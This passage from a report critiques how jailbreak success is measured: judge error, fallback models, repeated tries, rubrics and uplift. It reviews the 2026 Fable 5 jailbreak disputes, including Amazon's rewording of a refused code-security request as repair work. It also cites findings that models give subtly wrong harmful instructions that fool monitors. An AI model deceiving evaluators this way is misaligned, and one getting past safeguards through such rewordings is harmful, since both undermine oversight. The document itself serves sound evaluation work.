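Fallback makes this an easy mistake with Anthropic's Fable models. When Fable 5 launched, some testers used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to tell which model had answered, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. In the chat apps, the rest of the conversation stays on Opus after a switch unless the user changes back, so one blocked request can affect every later answer.

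When a request is sent by software, the saved response is much better evidence than a screenshot of the text alone. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* says the response includes the name of the model that answered. Testers can also leave fallback off, so that no substitute model answers. In the UK AI Security Institute's test software, a substitute answers only if the tester has named one and a classifier has declined the request.

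Customers who buy access from a reseller may not get the model they paid for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. They fingerprinted 24 models sold by three of these resellers, sending chosen questions and comparing the replies with those of known models. Eleven failed, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Harmfulness scores were below the official figure in some cases and nearly double it in others, so a jailbreak tested through a reseller might appear weaker or stronger than it is. A fingerprint can't prove which model is running, and the other 14 resellers may be better or worse.

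### Whether the result repeats

Model output is partly random, so the same prompt can get nine refusals and then an answer. To measure a jailbreak's reliability, a tester should send the exact prompt many times, each in a new conversation, and report how often it works.

Published success rates often hide the effect of repeated tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The new attack had 392 tries at each request, while the rival had one scored answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison couldn't show which attack was better. The researchers also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. They got at least one apparent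 success on 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, although it used a different judge.

An unreliable jailbreak can still be dangerous, because an attacker who recognises a good answer needs to get only one. A novice who gets ten different answers is worse off, because at most a few can be right and the novice may not know which.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 100. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found this problem in an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, that attack had the highest success rate of those tested, but the lowest once they corrected for the judge's false alarms. They recommend counting a request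 as a success only after the judge has flagged several answers to it.

### How judge models err

Early studies counted an answer as a success unless it began with a stock refusal phrase. This was easy to check, but it also counted nonsense and evasions as successes. Most researchers now use a judge model, either a classifier trained for the task or a general chatbot with grading instructions. A judge's performance is described by its precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and its recall, the share of harmful answers that it flags.

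In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave four judges the same 596 human-labelled answers. Gao's precision and recall figures imply the following success rates.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
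| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Using the smallest Qwen model as the judge would have made the attacks look nearly harmless, while using the classifier would have overstated their success. Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This works well for the classifier, lowering its rate from 53% to 44%, but it can't recover the successes that the other judges missed. The three chatbots were small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a leading model would probably be a better judge.

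The grading method matters as well as the model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six methods on two sets of human-labelled answers, using the same model for the five methods that needed a general-purpose one. The best, JADES, divides a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. JailbreakBench, which uses a single overall verdict, matched them on 85.5% of the second set, but more than a third of the answers it flagged there were false alarms. JADES's developers created the first set, which may have favoured their method, but JADES also did best on the second.

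The same method can give very different results in different studies. *JailMeter* (2026), which introduced Mu's second set, reports that the method from StrongREJECT, an older benchmark, caught only 25.71% of the successes in that set. Mu's results imply that it caught at least 74%. The two studies probably used different models to apply the grading instructions. *JailMeter* also reports that another method, JailbreakRadar, caught 98.63% of the successes but had a precision of only 29.09%. These figures imply that it flagged nearly 250 of the 330 answers to find 72 of the 73 real successes.

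A judge's precision also depends on how rare real successes are. Chouldechova and colleagues write the reported success rate as

R = T × a + F × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate, T is the judge's recall, and F is the share of harmless answers it flags. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and the judge catches 90% of the successes. If F is 5.8%, the rate Mu measured for JADES on the first set, the reported success rate is 0.9% + 5.7%, or 6.6%. Only about one in seven flagged answers is a real success. A judge that worked well on models that were easier to jailbreak can therefore produce mostly false alarms on models that are harder to jailbreak.

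Comparisons between models can also be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. If it flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers (T) and 16% of its harmless ones (F), that model's reported rate is 46%. If T is 90% and F is 30% for the second model, its reported rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

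Schwinn and colleagues found the worst performance by judges. They had people label 6,642 answers, and four specialised judges were right only slightly more often than chance on a balanced sample. But the people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. The finding is a reason to distrust judges on borderline answers, but it understates their accuracy on a typical mix of answers.

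Some of the requests that benchmarks treat as harmful aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reused a set of 160 requests, ten of which were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, might do so in seven, and clearly wouldn't in two. A model that helps with such requests may be scored as unsafe even when its answers break no rules.

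### Panels of judges

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco tested three Claude models. A first scorer flagged answers, and at least four of five judge models then had to confirm each one. The panel rejected between about 6% and 85% of the flagged answers, depending on the campaign.

The highest rejection rate came from iterative refinement against Opus 4.8. That attack ran in eight parallel streams and stopped when the scorer reported a success, so the scorer had many chances to make a mistake on each request. This may explain the high rejection rate. A false alarm could also stop an attack that would have worked a few messages later.

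The judges disagreed widely. Of 6,840 flagged answers, GPT-6 Astra Pro labelled 66.5% harmful, Qwen3.8 Max 66.0%, Grok 4.6 59.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 58.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%. Since Gemini usually voted no, the four-vote rule often required all the other judges to agree. Franco kept the individual votes, so the combined success rates of tree search and persuasion can be compared under every possible voting rule.

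| Model | One vote required | Two votes | Three votes | Four votes | All five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every voting rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, but much better if all five are required, so any comparison of those two models needs to include the rule used.

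Agreement among judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. Schwinn and colleagues found that their judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request and were consistently wrong, presumably because they had learned similar habits. Using models from five companies reduces this risk, but those models may still make the same mistakes. Franco read a small sample of the confirmed answers and found no pattern of false alarms, but has not had people check the tree-search and persuasion results on a large scale.

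The panel can't recover successes the first scorer missed, because it receives only the answers the scorer flagged. If the scorer missed a quarter of the harmful answers, even a perfect panel would report a rate a quarter too low. Franco therefore treats the published rates as lower bounds. Estimating how many successes are missing would require grading a random sample of the answers the scorer didn't flag.

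### Answers that refuse and then comply

Franco read a sample of answers to persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 that all five judges had called harmful. Franco also found that about a fifth of them opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational purpose, then supplied what the user had asked for, which makes them easy to misjudge. In one, the model declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things to recognise.

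If an answer opens with a refusal and then gives harmful content, a person or program that reads only the opening will count it as a refusal. In Gao's tests, putting one sentence of refusal in front of a harmful answer reversed between 39% and 88% of the small chatbots' correct verdicts, but only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. Two people checked 80 of the altered answers whose verdicts had changed, and the harmful content was still present in all of them. The added refusal still misled one of the two people in two cases.

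Franco argues that the panel was right to count these answers. The argument is convincing when the model refuses and then gives the complete method. A list of warning signs is harder to judge, because it may help a victim as much as an abuser. Whether it counts as a jailbreak should depend on how much usable detail it adds to what is already public.

The opposite problem is an answer that sounds harmful but wouldn't work. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with subtly incorrect instructions, even when they could refuse. These answers fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor in the study. Activation probes detected them reliably, but outside testers of a commercial model usually can't access its activations. Jailbreak scores can therefore include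 answers that wouldn't help an attacker.

### Whether the answer is correct

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a jailbreak can get a model to answer without the answer being much use. The paper's benchmark, StrongREJECT, gives refusals a score of zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are. The paper found that earlier automated judges had greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, partly because the techniques that got past a model's safety training also tended to make it less capable. But a specific, convincing answer can still be wrong, and few people have the expertise to tell.

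Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this difficulty by using harmless questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy that is lost:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

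Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under the most damaging attack, the tax was about 91%, leaving an accuracy of around 8%.

The loss of accuracy varied greatly between attacks. Many-shot prompts reduced accuracy only a little, while attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt reduced it the most. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack got past refusals and how accurate the resulting answers were. Two jailbreaks with the same success rate may therefore differ widely in how useful their answers are.

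They also tested a model's real safety training by rewording math problems to seem to be about weapons or crime. To rule out errors caused by the odd wording, they made a second version about unicorns and potions and kept only the problems the model solved in that form. Two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the weapons and crime problems, but its accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

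Larger versions of Llama 3.1 lost as much accuracy as smaller ones, which suggested that the tax might protect future models too. But in later tests on stronger models, the more capable ones lost less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured their accuracy on harmless science questions, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. It lost only 2% under the automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026.

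The two studies may disagree because they used different attacks. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the Claude study disguised the text with a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. The worst attacks on Llama rewrote the prompt, which can distort a question no matter how capable the target model is. However, Nikolić and colleagues did tell the attacking model not to change the question itself.

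Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make answers worse. This seems right for questions that mainly require knowledge. The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Across the models, it averaged 21.8% on the set that needed the most and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 used software tools to carry out a longer task, the average loss was 40%. An attacker who needs help through a whole project may therefore lose more than the headline figure.

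The study probably understates the tax in practice, for two reasons. For each jailbreak and set of questions, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking and kept the most accurate, but an attacker without the answers wouldn't know which was best. The questions were also multiple choice, and a model can pick the right option from a list without being able to write a complete and correct procedure. Separately, most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so the average includes many that an attacker couldn't use.

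### Rubrics and expert graders

Long written instructions have no answer key, so testers often grade them with a rubric, a list of details that a good answer should contain. To build one for its 2025 classifier trials, Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer each question many times, then extracted groups of technical keywords from the answers. The grading process rewrote any coded answer in plain English, and then a language model decided whether the answer covered enough of the list. The answers from the model without safeguards usually covered only about two thirds of the list, because different good answers mention different details.

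A rubric of this kind can confirm that an answer is on topic and detailed, but it is poor at finding mistakes. For example, a procedure with its steps in an impossible order can still contain every keyword. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* by having a model plant realistic errors in good chemistry answers. The rubric score fell for only 10.5% of the errors.

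As an alternative, they used a method they call anchored comparison, in which a strong model compares each answer with several reference answers, one part of the task at a time. It caught 50.9% of the planted errors. They also asked specialists to choose the more effective of two answers in 120 pairs. Anchored comparison agreed with the specialists 88% of the time. The rubric agreed with them 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 72% that would have come from always choosing the longer answer.

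The rubric also did badly on harmless procedures from a chemistry journal whose articles experts have checked. The journal's text contained about 40% of the expected keywords, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's version contained 82%. Because the keyword list came from models' answers, text scored higher for resembling those answers, whether or not it was more accurate. Anchored comparison rated the journal's text well above Claude's.

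These results favour having experts grade any answer claimed to be dangerous, but experts are scarce and slow. A practical compromise is to sort thousands of answers with automated graders and have specialists read a sample, including some that the graders rejected. The specialists should also grade answers from an unguarded version of the same model, without knowing which version wrote each answer. They need this comparison to tell whether a mistake came from the jailbreak or from the model's limits.

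### The limits of safe verification

Nobody can responsibly test weapon instructions by following them, which is normally the best check, so even the specialists in these studies judged only whether a procedure looked likely to work. They may overlook an error that would appear only in the laboratory, or reject an unfamiliar method that would succeed. Harmless tasks of similar difficulty help because researchers can check the answers fully, but the model may be better or worse at the dangerous tasks.

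Harmful output is easier to check in computer security. A tester can run a program against an offline copy of the target system and see whether it works. For tests of this kind, Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers versions of their models without safeguards. Testers would still have to consider whether a program that works against the copy would get past the defences of real systems.

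If a tester publishes a model's full answer, readers can check it, but anyone can also use it to cause harm. Removing the dangerous details leaves readers unable to judge whether those details were correct. The tester can instead give the complete record to the developer and an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish the method and the grades. Outsiders then have to trust the graders, so it matters that at least one of them is independent of both the developer and the tester.

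### From flagged answers to usable ones

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 requests for technical instructions, with the flagging and confirmation rates that Franco found for tree search against Opus 4.8. The remaining percentages are invented, because no study has followed one set of answers through every check. The example also assumes that the saved responses confirm which model wrote each answer.

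| Check | Share that passes | Answers left |
|---|---|---|
| First scorer flags the answer | 15.7% (Franco) | 157 |
| At least four of five judges confirm it | 54.4% (Franco) | 85 |
| The same prompt works again in most repeat attempts | 60% (invented) | 51 |
| Specialists find the answer correct and complete | 40% (invented) | 20 |
| It is specific enough for the intended user to act on | 50% (invented) | 10 |

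The tester could accurately report a success rate of 15.7%, 8.5% or 1%, depending on what counts as success. The 1% rate is closest to the share of answers that might help a malicious person, but that share depends on how much the person knows. A trained chemist could fill gaps that would stop a novice, and so could use more of the 20 correct answers. An expert might also need only one answer that worked once, in which case the repeat check would exclude some dangerous answers.

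The first scorer's misses would also change the total. FAR.AI's automated scoring missed 24% of real successes. If the scorer here missed the same share and the panel made no errors, the 1,000 requests would have produced about 112 harmful answers, 27 of which would never have reached the panel. At the same rates, about three of those 27 would have been usable.

These later checks apply to instructions. A threat or hate speech written by a model can do harm as soon as someone sends it, even if every factual statement in it is false.

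## Public jailbreak claims: the Claude Fable 5 disputes of 2026

Two jailbreak claims followed the release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and outsiders could make few of these checks on them. In the first, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects. In the second, Amazon researchers wrote a private report about getting the model to find flaws in software. The claims rested on different evidence, though people sometimes merge them. Anthropic links only Amazon's report to the government order that took Fable 5 offline.

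### Pliny's claim in June

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed on X to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by using several AI agents together. Pliny said they had obtained useful information about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. As evidence, they published several screenshots and a text they presented as the model's system prompt. The types of technique were familiar, and cyberpro256's *Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Raises AI Security Risks* (2026) lists disguised text, long context and divided requests among them.

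Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak. It said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It argued that Pliny had got the model to continue after a refusal, which left the separate classifiers working. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage more widely and reported no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce something truly dangerous.

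Outsiders can check only part of this reply. Experts can compare the published screenshots with textbooks and websites to see whether the information was already public. Pliny's full records might show which model wrote each answer, but only Anthropic knows how its classifiers scored the requests. Anthropic's wider review would also miss any jailbreak that its monitoring failed to recognise.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack, which is a stricter definition than it usually applies. Its usual definition also covers getting past refusal training, and under that definition Pliny may well have jailbroken Fable 5 without obtaining much of value. One of the subjects, psychological manipulation, is also outside the areas Anthropic listed for the classifiers at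 launch, which were computer security, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. An answer about manipulation could therefore be a real failure of refusal training even if every classifier worked.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) took a harsher view in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, writing that the guardrails meant to stop the model from creating cyberattacks were "bypassed within days". Neither Pliny nor Amazon showed anyone carrying out a cyberattack with Fable 5, so this goes further than the evidence. But Anthropic had announced a model "made safe for general use", and it is fair to point out how quickly people got past some of the safeguards. Matthias Urlichs, a reader, commented under the post that this meant "not much", because most users don't have Pliny's experience or tools. That is reassuring about casual users, but a criminal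 could copy a published technique or pay someone with the experience.

### What a screenshot can establish

An unedited screenshot shows that certain words appeared on a screen, but it doesn't show how many attempts came before that one, what the user had typed earlier, or whether the answer is correct.

Fallback makes a screenshot particularly weak evidence of which model wrote the answer. Fallback is rare in ordinary use but much more common on guarded subjects, and people who claim a jailbreak post answers on those subjects.

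Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sends 1,000 requests on such a subject. The classifier blocks 950, and the weaker fallback model answers 10% of these, or 95. Fable answers half of the 50 that get through, or 25. The weaker model wrote 95 of the 120 answers, or about 79%, even though the user had selected Fable throughout. A person could therefore post another model's work as Fable's in good faith.

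A screenshot of the whole conversation is better than a cropped one because it should include any fallback notice. Outsiders could check an alleged system prompt against the version Anthropic publishes, but they have no such reference for a screenshot of half an answer about chemistry. A screenshot is most useful for prompting someone with access to the records to look at the full conversation.

### Amazon's report

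Few people could read Amazon's evidence, which did not rely on screenshots. The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic gave her a copy of the evidence, and she wrote in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they reworded the request as ordinary repair work, Fable 5 complied. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

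Anthropic's description sounds more serious. Anthropic wrote that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told the news site Axios that these centred on "proofs of concept", small programs that show a flaw is real (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

The accounts probably describe much the same output. To test whether a repair works, a script has to try to exploit the flaw. If the attempt fails, the defender knows the repair worked. If it succeeds against an unrepaired system, it demonstrates an exploit, which gives an attacker a starting point. The attacker would usually need to do more work to turn that demonstration into a working attack on a real target.

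### How the government came to act

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly notified Anthropic of the finding, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary. The table combines Herrera and Nolan's reporting with Anthropic's posts and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

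| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Jassy tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
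| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The directive barred foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

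Each side blamed the other for how quickly this happened. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to the government said the government would never have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that, before the warning, the government had given no sign that it considered Fable a security threat. These sources were all anonymous, so it remains unclear whether Anthropic had a real chance to fix the jailbreak first.

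Accounts also differ on whether Pliny's post contributed. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, names it as the immediate cause. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that both Amazon and another researcher had alarmed the administration. But Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, and Anthropic's description of it matches Amazon's report. Most of the evidence therefore points to Amazon, but Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials, and what they said is not public.

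The directive doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that the government had presented its evidence only verbally. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order, though Bloomberg obtained a copy.

### The replay on weaker models

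To test whether the jailbreak had given anyone a new ability, Anthropic then gave the tasks in Amazon's report to less capable models. It found that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model and the weakest Claude tested.

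This is the best evidence in either dispute, because it compares the jailbroken output with what an attacker could already get elsewhere. If eight other models can write the same demonstration, Amazon's technique gave an attacker little or no uplift on that task. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, also told Axios, after talking to technical staff involved in the affair, that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

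Anthropic ran the replay in defense of its own product and did not state how many attempts each model needed. Other people can use the same models, but they can't repeat the test without Amazon's code and prompts.

The tasks may also have been too easy to show a difference in ability between the models. Anthropic described the flaws in the demonstration it first reviewed as minor, relatively simple and already known. Fable 5 and Haiku 4.5 could perform equally well on Amazon's tasks even if the same rewording would also get Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model can.

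That possibility seems closer to what worried the government. An administration official told Axios that other models were not considered national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the particular flaws mattered less than the fact that a simple rewording had got past the safeguards on an exceptionally capable model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The published replay covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A stronger test would apply the same technique to difficult flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and compare the results with those of weaker models.

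Anthropic also understated the exploit demonstration when it called the reported behaviour routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin. The list of uses it published after the model's return classes finding flaws that other models can find as low risk, but developing exploits as high risk and something the classifiers should block. By that list, the single demonstration was a more serious failure than the rest. Eight weaker models could produce it too, which is the reason to think it did little harm.

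### Moussouris and the open letter

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that Amazon had bypassed a guardrail at all. In her view, defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and helping with this work is the most valuable help a model can give them. She thought that nobody could meaningfully fix the reported behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defence.

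However, Fable 5 had refused the job when the researchers asked for it directly, so the rewording did get past a safeguard. Kahn (2026) also points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. Moussouris's argument is more convincing as a reason why the safeguard should never have blocked such work than as evidence that nobody bypassed it.

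Her description of the report carries weight because she has long experience of the subject and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Her account still calls for caution, because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer and no other outside expert had confirmed it. Someone familiar with the administration's thinking dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", but that has no bearing on whether she described the report correctly.

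Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories know from their own work how useful such models are to defenders. But Luta Security acknowledged that Moussouris's colleagues had not yet read the Amazon paper, so the number of signatures is not evidence of what the paper's researchers did.

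### The new classifier and the government's terms

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, and in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

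The 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't show how the classifier handles a new rewording. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described the jailbreak as "now addressed" in its newsletter (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*), which is fair for that technique alone. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The researchers' test results would be better evidence than Anthropic's summary of their opinion.

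Moussouris had been wrong that nobody could block the behaviour but right that blocking it would hamper defenders. In July she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Anthropic moved some way toward her position with Fable 5.1, released in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company began to let the public version find software vulnerabilities. Requests to generate exploits still go to a weaker model. Users of Anthropic's programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Within about three months of the directive, Anthropic was allowing much of what Amazon had obtained only by rewording its request.

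The government's terms included little about jailbreaks. Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW described. Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" if Anthropic failed to comply, Frenkel and Swanson reported. Anthropic separately promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

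During the negotiations, officials had reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. The reported terms don't require that, nor do they set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks or a minimum number of hours that one must take. In mid-June, a source familiar with the administration's thinking had suggested that the solution might be an "attitude fix", in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau later told Congress that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). The directive and the decision to lift it are therefore equally weak evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

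### 0DIN's eleven jailbreaks

A third claim attracted less attention. 0DIN, a company programme that pays researchers to report weaknesses in AI systems, tests each new model with its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks. Hall reports that 130 of them worked against Claude Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Fable 5. The suspension interrupted the test of Fable 5, so 0DIN calls 11 a minimum and expected it to rise.

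Hall credits Anthropic with real progress, and the fall from 91 to 11 probably does reflect the new classifiers. But such a catalogue tends to make new models look better than they are, because it consists of techniques that worked on earlier models, and developers have had time to train against them before the next release.

The counts are also not enough to judge how serious the 11 jailbreaks were. Hall does not give the size of the catalogue or the test for deciding that a jailbreak "worked", and shows none of the outputs. Some of the 11 may have obtained detailed help with hacking, or all of them may only have got the model past a refusal. It is unclear whether 0DIN excluded answers from Opus 4.8, the fallback model, against which 91 of its jailbreaks worked. 0DIN has a commercial reason to publicise such results, because it offers a scanner that tests models for known attacks.

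The count and a test that Anthropic described at launch could both be accurate, although they appear to conflict. In that test, an unnamed outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits or evading defences. 0DIN's catalogue may include other techniques, longer conversations and subjects with weaker safeguards. To check this, an independent tester would need the 11 techniques and the full records of the answers, and would have to sort the answers by subject and by the model that wrote them.

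### The withheld jailbreak of July

In July 2026, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but withheld it. A universal jailbreak would be a far more serious problem than the June screenshots or Amazon's report. Anthropic had stated on June 30 that nobody had discovered one for the model, but that statement predates Pliny's claim, so it can't refute it.

The claim is plausible. Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing before the launch, and the institute had broken every earlier system whose safeguards it tested. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, but none of this is evidence that Pliny had found one.

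Withholding a working universal jailbreak protects the public, but it also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the jailbreak exists. An independent body could check the claim without releasing the technique, by watching Pliny use it on new requests across a domain and having specialists grade the answers. Pliny could also have submitted the technique to the reporting programme that Anthropic opened on the bounty platform HackerOne when Fable 5 returned, although Anthropic would then be judging a claim against its own product.

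FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in its tests that month, but it used a fixed toolkit that might not have included anything like Pliny's technique. In September Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5. A universal jailbreak could still exist without being rated critical, because Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a lower score to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

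## What counts as uplift: baselines and severity scales

In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 mainly by arguing that weaker models could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is a claim about uplift, so its strength depends on how uplift is measured and what Fable 5 is compared with.

### Difference and ratio

Let p₀ be the probability that a person completes a harmful task with the tools they already have, and p₁ the probability if they also have the model. Uplift is then either a difference or a ratio:

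difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ / p₀

Relative and absolute uplift can rank the same cases in opposite orders. Suppose a jailbroken model raises a novice's chance of completing a task from 0.01% to 0.1%, and an expert's from 40% to 60%. The novice has the larger relative uplift (10 times versus 1.5 times), but the expert has the larger absolute uplift (20 percentage points versus 0.09). A headline about a tenfold increase would be accurate, although 999 in 1,000 novices would still fail.

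The difference can also mislead, because it leaves out how many people try. If 20,000 novices and 50 experts attempted the task, the model would add about 18 successes among the novices and 10 among the experts.

A ratio also can't rise much when the baseline is high. If someone succeeds 80% of the time without the model, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, even if the model makes success certain. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is undefined. The safest practice is to publish p₀ and p₁ themselves, since readers can calculate the rest.

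Neither measure captures speed. An expert who would have succeeded without the model shows zero uplift on both, but if the model cuts a week's work to a day, that expert can attack seven targets in the time one used to take.

### The actor, the task, the time and the baseline

An uplift figure means little until one specifies who is attempting what, by when, and with what other help.

The same answer can help one actor a great deal and another not at all, depending on their skill. A clear explanation of basic laboratory technique may help a student but not a virologist, who already knows it. A hint about an unusual shortcut may help only the virologist, because the student can't act on it.

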